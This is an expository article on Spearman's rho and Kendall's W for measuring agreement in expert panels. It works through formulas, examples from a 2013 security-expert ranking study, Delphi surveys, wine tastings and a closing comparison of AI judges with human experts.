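# Spearman's rho and Kendall's W as measures of agreement in expert panels

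## Ranking by a panel of experts: the basic measures

Spearman's rho and Kendall's W measure how closely rankings of the same items agree. Spearman's rho, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, compares two rankings. It runs from -1, when one ranking reverses the other, to 1, when the two match exactly. Kendall's W, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, measures agreement across a whole group of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. When several experts have ranked the same list, researchers often use W to measure agreement across the group and rho to compare each expert's ranking with the group's average ranking.

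Miller, Appleby and colleagues (2013) use both measures in *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis*, a study of how much security professionals' judgements vary. Thirty-nine professionals from seven groups each ranked the same ten scenarios by difficulty. They came from government and commercial firms, and their jobs ranged from software architecture to specialist evaluation. The researchers, most of them at the University of Nottingham, worked with CESG, then the British government's technical authority for information security, which could call on more experts than academics can usually reach.

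Six CESG experts tried the method first. A senior colleague briefed them and answered their questions, the six agreed on a list of ten scenarios, and each then ranked the ten without talking to the others. The researchers averaged each scenario's ranks and sorted the averages into a group order. The experts' rhos with that order were between 0.77 and 0.96, and W was 0.82. The same calculation on six random rankings gave a W of 0.12. This comparison uses only one random set, and the rhos show a less clear difference than W does. One random ranking had a rho of 0.75 with the average of the six, which included that ranking.

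For the main exercise, the researchers tightened the scenario descriptions and had all thirty-nine experts rank the scenarios under examination-like conditions. The seven groups differed a good deal.

| Group | Experts | Kendall's W | Mean rho with the group's own average | Experts with rho below 0.3 against all 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0 |
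| D | 4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 2 |
| F | 8 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 1 |
| G | 5 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1 |

Miller and colleagues warn against reading the W column as a ranking of the groups by competence. Group D's members might work together every day in the same office, while group G's might live in different parts of the country and never have met. Miller and colleagues could not check this because of restrictions on what they could publish about the groups.

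They then compared each expert's ranking with the average ranking of all thirty-nine. The rhos ran from -0.16 to 0.96, with a median of 0.77 (own calculation). Twenty-six experts had a rho above 0.7, which the researchers marked as particularly strong correlation, and five had a rho below 0.3 (-0.16, -0.02, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.28), which they marked as particularly weak. Those five may not really judge differently from their colleagues, since some experts in any panel will have the lowest correlations.

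The experts' individual ranks varied more than a median of 0.77 might suggest. One scenario received every rank from first to tenth, and at least nine of the ten scenarios received eight or more different ranks. The average rankings of the seven groups were much more alike than the individual rankings.

### Why rank at all

A rater, also called an expert or judge, is a person who ranks or scores a set of items. The raters who judge the same items form a panel. If m is the number of raters and n is the number of items, the 2013 panel had m = 39 and n = 10.

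Ranking puts items in order by some quality and numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This discards the size of the gaps between items. Rider (1952), in *The Statistical Analysis of Ranked Data*, a manual written for the US Air Force, ranks four men by height, the tallest at 6 feet 2 inches and the shortest at 5 feet 7. The gaps between neighbours are 2 inches, 1 inch and 4 inches, yet in ranks every gap is 1. However, ranking also prevents one or two very large values from dominating a calculation, and people can rank things that they cannot measure, such as personality or beauty of design.

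Another reason to use ranks with panels is that people use rating scales differently. Suppose one rater scores three items 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, and a stricter colleague scores them 4, 2 and 1. They have no score in common, and averaging their scores would mix two private scales, but their ranks are identical. The rating scale in the security exercise also left room for such differences. *Modelling cyber-security experts' decision making processes using aggregation operators* (Miller, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) covers the same thirty-nine experts, who had also rated components of the scenarios from 0 to 100. Nobody had told them what 0 or 100 meant, and the researchers call the scale completely arbitrary. The ranking task avoided that problem because the experts only had to decide whether one scenario was harder than another, but it didn't show how much harder.

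Ranking discards some usable information, even when the raters' scores are uncalibrated. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers the case most favourable to ranks, in which each reviewer distorts the scale in an arbitrary and unknown way, and proves that a suitable method using the scores still beats every method that uses only the rankings. The theorem is about finding the better items, which is a different task from measuring agreement.

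### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient computed on ranks. For n items, the mean rank is (n + 1)/2. Subtracting this mean from each rater's rank for an item gives two signed distances, which are multiplied together. The product is positive if both raters place the item on the same side of the mean and negative if they place it on opposite sides. Rho is the sum of these products divided by the sum that two identical rankings would produce, which is (n³ - n)/12 when there are no ties.

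A shortcut gives the same result. Write d for the difference between the two ranks of an item. Then

rho = 1 - 6·sum(d²)/(n³ - n).

The short formula for rho works because both raters assign the same ranks, 1 to n. The squared rank differences therefore add up to (n³ - n)/6 minus twice the sum of the products of the two raters' deviations from the mean rank. Substituting this relation into the full correlation formula gives the short one. If either rater has tied items, the short formula gives a wrong answer and the full correlation is needed.

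Take two raters and five items.

| Item | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second rater's rank | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Difference | -1 | 1 | 0 | -1 | 1 |
| Difference squared | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n = 5, n³ - n = 120, so rho = 1 - (6 × 4)/120 = 0.8. Rho can also be calculated from the ranks' deviations from their mean, which is 3. The products of the paired deviations are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. The largest possible sum is 10, so rho is again 8/10 = 0.8.

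The shortcut also makes the 2013 figures easier to picture (the rest of this paragraph and the next are calculations made for this report). With ten items, n³ - n is 990, so each unit in the sum of squared differences lowers rho by about 0.006. The best-matching expert, at 0.96, had a sum of 6, the same as three separate swaps of neighbouring items would give. The lowest expert, at -0.16, had a sum of 192. Random rankings average 165 and a complete reversal gives 330, so this expert was about as far from the panel's order as a random ranking would be, and far from reversing it.

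Because rho is calculated from squared differences in rank, a few large differences can lower it sharply. A rater who ranked ten items as the panel did, but swapped the first and last, would have a sum of squared differences of 162 and a rho of 0.02. That is lower than the rho of three of the five experts whom the researchers marked as weakly correlated. A rho near zero can come from general disorder or from a sharp dispute about two items, and the ranks are needed to tell which.

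Kendall's tau, an alternative to rho, counts the pairs of items that two raters put in the same order and subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders. Kendall's W is a different statistic. For one pair of rankings, Rider gets a rho of 0.6 and a tau of 0.4, and on the whole prefers tau. Because the two can differ this much on the same data, a rule of thumb for "strong" agreement on one does not apply to the other.

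### Order, values and truth

People who say a panel agrees may mean that its members put the items in the same order, give them the same values, or are right. Rho and W directly measure only how similar the orders are.

Raters can rank cases identically but give them different scores. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) notes that two raters with the same rankings and equal average scores will still disagree about who passes a fixed threshold if one of them spreads the scores more widely. For example, if one rater scores five patients 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and another scores them 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 (invented figures), both average 8 and rho is exactly 1. At a threshold of 10, the first rater flags only the fifth patient and the second also flags the fourth, so if treatment depends on the threshold, the fourth patient's care depends on who did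 the rating.

Real panels show the same gap. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), five language models judged AI responses produced under different conditions. Rho was between 0.86 and 0.93 for the ten pairs of judges. Krippendorff's alpha, which also drops when raters use different parts of the scale, was 0.66, just under the 0.667 that the researchers took as the threshold for substantial reliability. The judges largely agreed on which conditions gave better responses but agreed less on how good the responses were. Rho is enough for choosing the best condition, but alpha matters if somebody plans to act on a score of, say, 4 out of 5.

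Rider distinguishes agreement from correctness with a simple test in which a person orders four objects of the same size but different weights. Scales give the correct order, and a coefficient computed against it measures the person's skill. If a second person's ranking replaces the correct order, the calculation is the same, but the coefficient measures only how alike the two rankings are, and both may be wrong.

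The 2013 exercise had no objective standard for checking the experts' rankings. Its researchers measured the experts' distance from the ranking of the person who designed the scenarios, and who presumably understood them best, but they declined to call that ranking correct. They did not present the panel's consensus as "ground truth" either, though they think it is more likely to be right where expertise is high and agreement is strong. That conjecture is reasonable, but their data could not test it. Nor did they treat outliers as mistaken. Some may have less experience, but others may know something new that the rest of the panel has yet to learn.

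### Delphi surveys

Forecasters rely on expert panels because the outcome is not yet known. The method most closely associated with such panels is the Delphi survey, which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. By the late 1960s, according to *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), companies were using it mainly to forecast technological developments, and public bodies were using it for planning in education, transport and health.

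A Delphi survey has three defining features. The experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers summarise the answers, return the summary to the panel and ask again, usually for several rounds. At the end they take a statistical aggregate of the last round, such as the median, as the group's opinion. The design lets experts learn from one another while limiting the influence of dominant personalities, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform.

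In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, asking them, among other things, how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over the next five years. They defined consensus by how close the answers were. For the five-point questions about who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for it, at least 90% of the answers had to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% had to fall exactly on it. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) measured agreement on order instead. Its experts ranked pieces of code over three Delphi rounds, and W rose from 0.74 to 0.85 to 0.93.

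A panel can meet Saeri and colleagues' criterion on every item and still have a W close to zero. This happens when seven raters in ten answer 4 on each item and the other three answer 5, with different people in the minority each time, because the raters' orderings then have almost nothing in common.

Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most cases opinions start wide apart and draw closer with every round, so a high W in the last round is partly a product of the feedback. The thirty-nine security professionals ranked alone and in silence, so their coefficients measure agreement between separate judgements, whereas the 0.93 in the code study measures agreement after the experts had seen one another's answers. For that reason, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises researchers to fix the stopping rule in advance and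 to report the statistic they used to judge consensus. Even then, it adds, a Delphi supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger".

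## How Kendall's W is computed and what it averages

Every value of W quoted so far, from 0.33 for one group of security professionals to 0.93 for the last round of the code study, comes from adding up the ranks that each item received. With three raters and five items, an item that everyone ranks first has a rank sum of 3, and an item that everyone ranks last has a rank sum of 15. When raters disagree, high and low ranks fall on the same item and partly cancel, so the rank sums are closer together. The total of all the rank sums stays the same, because each rater assigns the ranks 1 to n once, and these add up to n(n + 1)/2. W measures how unevenly that total is spread across the items, which depends on how much the raters agree.

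Take the two raters from the earlier example of rho and add a third.

| Item | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second rater's rank | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Third rater's rank | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank sum | 4 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Distance from the mean sum | -5 | -3 | -1 | 4 | 5 |
| Distance squared | 25 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 25 |

The rank sums total 45, so their mean is 9. The sum of their squared distances from 9, called S, is 76. W is S divided by the largest value S could have taken. S is largest when all three rankings are identical, which would give rank sums of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and an S of 90. So W = 76/90 = 0.844.

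The same reasoning gives the general formula. In a unanimous panel the rank sums are m, 2m, 3m and so on up to nm, which is m times an ordinary ranking. The squared distances are therefore m² times those of a single ranking, and those add up to (n³ - n)/12, the same quantity that appears in the formula for rho. Dividing S by this maximum gives

W = 12S / (m²(n³ - n)).

Legendre's *Species Associations* (2005), an article about using W in ecology, also gives a formula that does not require subtracting the mean. If S' is the sum of the squared rank sums, then W = (12S' - 3m²n(n + 1)²) / (m²(n³ - n)). In the example, S' is 481, so W is (5,772 - 4,860)/1,080, which is again 0.844.

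W is also the variance of the items' mean ranks divided by the variance of a single ranking. Here the mean ranks are 1.33, 2, 2.67, 4.33 and 4.67, which are less spread out than the ranks 1 to 5 because the raters' differences partly average out. Averaging the three rankings kept 84% of the variance.

### W and the mean pairwise rho

W contains the same information as the average of Spearman's rho over all pairs of raters (the mean pairwise rho), even though the calculation never compares one rater with another.

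To see why, write each rank as a distance from the mean rank, which is 3 for five items. The three raters' distances for item a are -2, -1 and -2, and they add up to -5, the distance in the table. Squaring a sum of three numbers gives the square of each number plus twice the product of each pair of numbers. S therefore has two parts:

- **Squares.** Each rater's squared distances add up to (n³ - n)/12, which is 10 here, so three raters contribute 30.
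- **Products.** For any two raters, the products of their distances add up to their rho times 10. The three pairs have rhos of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, so the products add up to 23. Doubling this gives 46.

The two parts make 76, as before. For m raters there are m(m - 1)/2 pairs, and the same steps lead to

W = (1 + (m - 1)·rho-mean) / m,

where rho-mean is the mean pairwise rho. In the example rho-mean is 0.767, and (1 + 2 × 0.767)/3 = 0.844. Turned round, the formula recovers the mean pairwise rho from a published W:

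rho-mean = (mW - 1) / (m - 1).

Both formulas are exact when there are no ties.

The rho values can be arranged in a square table with a row and a column for each rater, where each cell holds the rho between its row's rater and its column's rater. The diagonal cells compare raters with themselves, so they all contain 1. W is the average of the whole table, including the diagonal. In the example, the nine cells hold three 1s and two each of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. They add up to 7.6, so W is 7.6/9, or 0.844.

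The relation between W and the mean Spearman rho is also useful when some raters skip items, because the basic form of W requires every rater to rank every item. In that case, according to its documentation, the R function *KendallW* switches to a generalised method based on the mean rho.

### Why W depends on the size of the panel

The diagonal of 1s makes up a large share of the table in a small panel and a small share in a large one. With two raters it fills half the cells, and with forty it fills one in forty. The same level of agreement between raters therefore produces a higher W in a smaller panel (own calculations from the formula):

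| Mean pairwise rho | W, 2 raters | W, 5 raters | W, 10 raters | W, 40 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The top row shows the average values for unrelated rankings. With two raters, rho is 0 and W is 0.5, which a reader could easily mistake for moderate agreement. The distortion is largest when agreement is weak. At a mean pairwise rho of 0.70, moving from five raters to forty lowers W by only 0.05.

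Ranking panels of different sizes by W can put them in the wrong order of agreement. Suppose a panel of five has a W of 0.28 and a panel of forty has a W of 0.20. The mean pairwise rho is 0.10 for the panel of five and 0.18 for the panel of forty, so the panel with the lower W agrees more. AgreeStat's *Measures of Association and Concordance*, a chapter from a handbook on agreement between raters, warns that W may be problematic for comparing two studies, and unequal panel sizes are one reason.

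The seven groups in the 2013 security study had between four and eight members. Converting their W values gives the following (own calculations, from W rounded to two places):

| Group | Experts | Kendall's W | Mean pairwise rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| B | 6 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| C | 6 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| D | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| E | 5 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| F | 8 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| G | 5 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

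The groups rank in the same order on W and on mean pairwise rho, but the lower ones look different. Group G's W of 0.33 seems to put it a third of the way to unanimity, while the mean rho between pairs of its members is only 0.16. Groups E and F are 0.08 apart on W but 0.15 apart on mean pairwise rho because F has three more members.

*Estimating Concordance in a Set of Rank Orders*, a 1968 article, called W difficult to interpret because it is neither the average correlation between the raters nor the reliability of their average order. W can be converted to that average correlation, the mean pairwise rho, by subtracting 1/m, the average value of W for unrelated rankings, and dividing by 1 - 1/m, the largest possible difference, where m is the number of raters. Fagot (1994), in *An ordinal coefficient of relational agreement for multiple judges*, found that W corrected for chance is equivalent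 to a coefficient that also covers the average Spearman rho. A study that reports W should at least give the number of raters so that readers can make the conversion.

### What a W of zero means

W cannot be negative, because S is a sum of squares. W is 0 when every item has the same rank sum. For two raters, this happens when one ranking reverses the other and rho is -1. As Rider points out, if a second rater completely disagrees with the first, a third cannot completely disagree with both. The mean pairwise rho therefore cannot fall below -1/(m - 1), which is -0.5 for three raters and about -0.03 for forty.

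A W of 0 is therefore lower than chance usually produces. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), a paper on neural networks, uses W to check whether six network designs rank six kinds of attack in the same order, and it describes a W of 0 as agreement no better than chance. With six rankings, the average W produced by chance is 1/6, or about 0.17. The paper's significance test avoids this problem because it compares the observed W with values from randomly generated rankings. The six random rankings in the 2013 security study had a W of 0.12, which is close to the chance average.

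Rider's worked example shows how much of a W can be due to chance. Three raters rank five items, and the rank sums are 8, 9, 5, 10 and 13, which gives an S of 34 and a W of 0.38. The three rhos between the raters are 0.4, -0.3 and 0.1 (own calculation), with a mean of 0.07. The W of 0.38 is only slightly above 0.33, the average W for three unrelated rankings.

Negative rhos lower W, so W suits only raters who judge the same quality in the same direction. Legendre recommends it for panels that assess sports performances, wines or restaurants, and advises against it in fields such as the classification of species by body measurements, where a strong negative correlation is as informative as a strong positive one. A misread instruction can cause the same problem in an expert panel. If the third rater in the worked example had numbered the items from last to first, the ranks would have been 5,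 3, 4, 2 and 1, and W would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.18 although the rater's opinion was unchanged (own calculation).

### Friedman's test

Kendall's W is based on an older statistic, which Milton Friedman introduced in 1937 in a paper on analysis of variance, a method for testing whether several groups have different means. The usual form assumes that the data follow a bell-shaped curve, and Friedman avoided this assumption by replacing the measurements with ranks. For example, if twenty patients each try four painkillers, a researcher can rank the painkillers within each patient and check whether their rank sums differ by more than chance would explain.

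Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published W in 1939, in *The Problem of m Rankings*. The help pages of StatsDirect, a statistics program, note that some also credit Wallis with it independently. The two statistics differ only by a multiplier:

Friedman's chi-square = m(n - 1)W.

For the three raters above, this is 3 × 4 × 0.844, or 10.1. Because the number of raters is a factor in the formula, the same W is stronger evidence of agreement when it comes from more raters. Deciding whether a particular W is significant takes further steps.

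Friedman's test and the test of Kendall's W give the same answer, but they state their null hypotheses differently. Friedman's null hypothesis is that the items do not really differ, so their ranks are random and their rank sums should be about equal. Kendall's is that the raters produced their rankings independently of one another. Legendre explains that if Friedman's null hypothesis is true, so is Kendall's.

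W may be low because raters understand the subject differently, or because the items are so alike that there is little basis for ranking them. Ten scenarios of almost equal difficulty would give a low W even in a panel of excellent judges, and W alone cannot show which explanation applies.

A significant W can also mislead, because it shows only that some of the raters agree. Legendre's example treats four mite species as the raters and ranks ten sites by each one's abundance. W is 0.44, and the test rejects independence at the 5% level. But the six pairwise rhos range from -0.42 to 0.84, and one species has no clear positive correlation with any of the other three.

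### Averaging Kendall's tau instead

Averaging over all pairs of raters also works with measures other than rho. The mathematician M. D. Taylor describes it as one general way to extend a measure of agreement from two variables to many. For rankings, the main alternative to average rho is average Kendall's tau, which A. S. C. Ehrenberg proposed in 1952 in *On Sampling from a Population of Rankers*. Kendall and Babington Smith had used a coefficient of the same form in 1940 for judges who compare items two at a time.

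Average tau extends tau to every pair of raters. For each pair of items, it adds 1 if the two raters agree about the order and subtracts 1 if they disagree, then divides the total by the number of comparisons, m(m - 1)/2 × n(n - 1)/2. The three raters in the worked example make three pairs and the five items make ten, so there are 30 comparisons. The raters agree in 24 and disagree in 6, so average tau is (24 - 6)/30 = 0.6, compared with a mean pairwise rho of 0.767.

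Average tau translates into a probability more simply than W or the mean pairwise rho does. For two of the three raters and two of the five items picked at random, the chance that the raters put the items in the same order is 24/30, or 80%. For unrelated rankings, average tau is also 0 on average in a panel of any size, whereas the average value of W depends on m.

Tallying the raters' votes on each pair of items gives the same count. For example, all three raters put a before c, while two put a before b and one put b before a. The raters are unanimous on seven of the ten item pairs and split two to one on the other three, which account for all six disagreements. In a large panel, this is much quicker than comparing raters one pair at a time, which would take 35,100 comparisons for 40 raters and ten items. The tally also shows that average tau can be fairly low even with solid majorities.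 If 30 of 40 raters favoured the same order for every pair of items, average tau would be only 0.23 (own calculation).

Like rho, W is sensitive to a few large differences in rank, while average tau is less affected by them. In the earlier example, swapping the first and last of ten items lowered rho to 0.02. The swap reverses only 17 of the 45 item pairs, so tau is 0.24 (own calculation).

W and average tau can also differ on whether a panel has any shared view. Suppose that 39 raters rank three items and split evenly between the orders a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Each item comes first, second and third equally often, so the rank sums are equal and W is 0. Yet a two-thirds majority (26 of the 39 raters) ranks a before b, b before c, and c before a. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, because the majorities do not combine into an order. Average tau is 0.09 (own calculation), low but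 above zero, because it depends on the size of the majorities and not on whether they are consistent with one another. If the purpose is to produce one collective ranking, W is the more useful measure.

There is also a statistical argument for average tau. *Asymptotic Theory for Measures of Concordance* (Alvo, Cabilio and Feigin, 1982) studies how measures built on different rank correlations behave when all the rankings are random. It also reports that average tau has superior Bahadur efficiency, meaning that its p-value shrinks faster as data accumulate. This is a reason to prefer average tau for detecting weak agreement in a very large panel, but not for describing how strongly forty experts agree.

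## Comparing each rater with the panel's mean ranking

W and average tau each describe a whole panel with one number, so neither shows where a particular rater stands. To find that out, researchers compare each rater's ranking with the panel's mean ranking:

1. Average the ranks that each item received.
2. If a clean order is wanted, re-rank the averages, so that the item with the lowest average becomes 1, the next 2, and so on.
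3. Correlate each rater's ranks with the result.

The rater-panel correlation is the correlation between one rater's ranks and the panel's mean ranks from step 1, which include that rater's own ranks. Miller and colleagues also applied step 2, so their figures are Spearman's rhos between two rankings.

In the three-rater example, the mean ranks of items a to e are 1.33, 2, 2.67, 4.33 and 4.67. Re-ranked, they become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two versions give different correlations (own calculations):

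| Rater | Correlation with the mean ranks | Correlation with the re-ranked means |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.979 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.871 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.907 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.919 | 0.9 |

Re-ranking gives the first rater a perfect score, because that rater's order happens to match the panel's. It also hides how little the panel separated items d and e. Two raters put d before e and one put e before d, and the items' mean ranks differ by only 0.33. After re-ranking they are a full place apart, like items c and d, whose means differ by 1.67. This lowers the score of the second rater, who reversed d and e, more than the third's. The mean ranks are the better reference unless somebody needs a final order for its own sake.

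### Why the average is the square root of W

The average in the middle column, 0.919, is the square root of the panel's W of 0.844. This holds for every panel whose raters give no ties, as long as the means are not re-ranked.

The proof uses rank sums instead of mean ranks, because dividing the sums by m does not change any correlation. The sum of the squared deviations of one rater's ranks from their mean is q = (n³ - n)/12, so q is 10 for five items. As before, S is the sum of the squared deviations of the rank sums from their mean. For one rater, P is the sum, over all items, of the rater's deviation times the rank sum's deviation. The correlation between the rater and the panel is then P/√(qS).

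In the example, the first rater's distances are -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, and the rank sums' distances are -5, -3, -1, 4 and 5. Their products add up to a P of 27, and 27/√760 is 0.979. The other two raters have P values of 24 and 25.

The three values of P add up to 76, which is S. This is no coincidence, since on each item the raters' distances add up to the rank sum's distance, so adding P over all raters multiplies each rank-sum distance by itself. The correlations therefore add up to S/√(qS), or √(S/q). Since W is S/(m²q), this equals m√W, and dividing by the m raters gives

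average rater-panel correlation = √W.

Re-ranking the panel's mean ranks lowers the raters' average correlation with the reference. For any reference order, that average is √W multiplied by the correlation between the order and the mean ranks. In the example, √W is 0.919 and the re-ranked order correlates 0.979 with the mean ranks, so the average is 0.919 × 0.979 ≈ 0.9, the value in the last column. The average is highest when the reference is the mean ranks.

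The seven groups in the 2013 security study fit the identity closely. The published mean rhos are between 0.01 and 0.03 below the square roots, as one would expect if re-ranking had cost a little each time (own calculations from the rounded W values):

| Group | Kendall's W | Square root of W | Published mean rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
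| D | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| F | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| G | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The study reports mean rho and W side by side. Group D's lead on both is a single finding, because mean rho is the square root of W. Mean rho is therefore larger than W whenever W is between 0 and 1, which makes agreement look stronger.

The identity also gives a minimum for W in the whole panel of thirty-nine. The experts' rhos with the overall ranking average 0.68. Re-ranking can only have lowered that average, so W was at least 0.68 squared, or 0.46, which corresponds to a mean pairwise rho of about 0.45 (own calculations). On average, two experts agreed with each other much less than with the overall ranking, which helps to explain why individual ranks were so scattered despite a median rho of 0.77.

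### The part-whole effect

Raters correlate better with the panel's mean ranking than with one another for two reasons. Averaging cancels many of the raters' individual quirks, which makes the mean more stable than any single ranking. The mean also includes each rater's own ranks, so part of the correlation is the rater's agreement with his or her own ranking. Statisticians call this a part-whole effect.

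Random rankings show the size of the second effect. If the rankings are unrelated, the products of a rater's distances with the other raters' distances average 0, which leaves only the product with the rater's own distances, q. The rank sums of m unrelated rankings have an S of about mq, so the rater-panel correlation is about q/√(q × mq), or 1/√m. That is 0.41 for a panel of six, 0.35 for eight and 0.16 for forty. This result agrees with the identity, because the average W for unrelated rankings is 1/m.

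Miller and colleagues noted that each expert should show some agreement with the group mean because the mean includes that expert's own ranking. For their six random rankings, the rhos with the mean averaged 0.33. This is below the 0.41 expected for six random rankings, mainly because that set's W was 0.12, which has a square root of 0.35. The six real experts' rhos averaged 0.88, so averaging alone does not explain their agreement.

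### Leave-one-out correlation

The remedy is to remove the rater from the mean before correlating. The leave-one-out correlation compares each rater's ranks with the mean ranks of the other m - 1 raters. For the first rater in the example, the other two give rank sums of 3, 4, 5, 9 and 9, and the correlation with those is 0.950. The three raters compare as follows (own calculations):

| Rater | Rater-panel correlation | Leave-one-out correlation |
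|---|---|---|
| First | 0.979 | 0.950 |
| Second | 0.871 | 0.718 |
| Third | 0.907 | 0.791 |

The second rater's rho falls most when each rater's own ranking is left out of the mean. A rater who differs from the others pulls the mean towards his or her own ranking, which raises that rater's rho.

A published rater-panel correlation can be converted without the original ranks, if the study also gives W and m. Write c for the rater-panel correlation and s for m√W. Then

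leave-one-out correlation = (cs - 1) / √(s² - 2cs + 1).

The 1s in the formula remove the rater's own ranks. They hardly matter when s is large, as it is in a big panel with reasonable agreement. The conversion changes how far each rater appears to stand from the panel, but it keeps the raters in the same order unless W is below 1/m², which is 0.11 for three raters and practically 0 for forty.

In small panels, excluding an expert's own ranking from the panel mean can greatly lower the correlation. In group G, an expert whose correlation with the group equals the average of 0.57 would have a leave-one-out correlation of only 0.27. The figure falls from 0.62 to 0.36 in group E, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 in group D (own calculations). Group D's members predict one another's rankings well, whereas much of the apparent agreement in group G comes from comparing experts with a mean that includes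 their own rankings.

In the full panel of thirty-nine, leaving each expert out of the mean they are compared with lowers the median rho from 0.77 to about 0.75. It lowers the rho of one of the five weakly correlated experts from 0.28 to about 0.25, and the lowest rho from -0.16 to about -0.20. The corrected figures were calculated for this report and are approximate because the study re-ranked the means. The inclusion of each expert's own ranking in the mean therefore explains little of the difference between the average rho of 0.68 and the mean pairwise rho of about 0.45. Nearly all of the difference arises because an average over many people is more stable than one person's ranking, and it remains so when one expert is left out.

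### One judge's contribution to W

Legendre approaches the individual rater from the side of W. For each judge, he averages the judge's rhos with all the others. He then puts this mean into the formula that turns a mean pairwise rho into W, which gives the judge's contribution:

contribution = (1 + (m - 1) × the judge's mean rho with the others) / m.

A rater's contribution is the average of that rater's row in the square table of rhos from the previous section, including the 1 on the diagonal. In the example, the first rater's row holds 1, 0.8 and 0.9, so the contribution is 0.9. The second rater's contribution is 0.8 and the third's is 0.833. The average of these three row averages is the average of the whole table, which is the panel's W, 0.844.

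The contribution and the rater-panel correlation are closely tied. The average of a judge's row equals P/(mq), with P and q as defined above, and the rater-panel correlation is P/√(qS). Since √(qS) equals mq√W,

contribution = rater-panel correlation × √W.

The first rater's contribution is 0.979 × 0.919 = 0.9. Within one panel √W is constant, so the two measures always put the raters in the same order, and reporting both does not provide an independent check. Across panels they can order raters differently, because a rater in a panel with a lower W has a lower contribution for the same rater-panel correlation.

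The contribution includes the judge's correlation of 1 with itself, so it too has a part-whole effect. Species 23, one of the four mite species that Legendre treats as judges, had rhos of -0.42, 0.01 and -0.09 with the other three, a mean of -0.17, yet its contribution to W was 0.12. Its rater-panel correlation was also positive, at 0.18, but its leave-one-out correlation was -0.19 (own calculations from the published ranks). Someone who saw only the contribution and the rater-panel correlation would conclude that this judge agreed weakly with the group, when its correlation with the others was in fact slightly negative.

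The R package vegan implements Legendre's method and prints each judge's mean rho with the others beside the judge's contribution. According to its help page, *Kendall coefficient of concordance*, a negative mean rho shows that a species, treated here as a judge, clearly does not belong to its group. This mean correctly leaves out the judge's correlation of 1 with itself. The package can also test whether one judge agrees with the rest more than expected by chance.

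### Wine tasters

Wine tasters have compared their rankings in this way for decades. Two Princeton economists, Orley Ashenfelter and Richard Quandt, helped to found a tasting group in the 1980s that has since ranked 1,708 wines in 244 blind tastings. Malkiel (2024), a member of the group, describes its routine in *Tastings at Tea Time*. Eight tasters each rank eight wines, with no ties allowed. The group adds up each wine's ranks to get its "votes against", and the wine with the lowest total wins. The taster whose ranking correlates least with the group's receives a special mention "for his individuality".

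*Analyzing a wine tasting statistically* (Ashenfelter and Quandt, 2018; first published in 1999) proposed simple statistical techniques for wine tastings and applied them to the "Judgment of Paris", the 1976 tasting at which French judges preferred Californian wines to French ones. *Measurement and Inference in Wine Tasting* (Quandt, 2006) later discussed "votes against", Kendall's W and related measures of agreement among tasters.

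The Princeton tasters rarely agree. W was 0.04 for a tasting of different vintages from one château and 0.06 for a set of 1995 Bordeaux. The exception was a Champagne tasting, at 0.61, which included a two-dollar Russian sparkling wine that every taster thought undrinkable. By the square-root identity, a W of 0.04 means that the tasters' average correlation with the group was 0.20, while eight people ranking at random would average about 0.35. At such a tasting, the special mention goes to the person furthest from an average that reflects almost no agreement. Re-ranking the wines by their totals would make this worse. As Malkiel notes, with eight tasters and little agreement, many wines have totals in the mid-30s, and ranking them turns a difference of one vote into a whole place.

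### Leave-one-out as a benchmark for AI judges

Many researchers who use AI models to score texts or code compare the model's scores with the average of human experts' scores, but compare the experts with one another in pairs. The two figures are not comparable, for the same reason that the thirty-nine security experts agreed better with their average than with one another.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), sixteen experts and an AI judge scored the same material from 1 to 5. The judge's rho with the experts' mean was 0.715, while the mean rho between pairs of experts was 0.158. The researchers concluded that the judge matches aggregate expert opinion more consistently than any single expert matches another.

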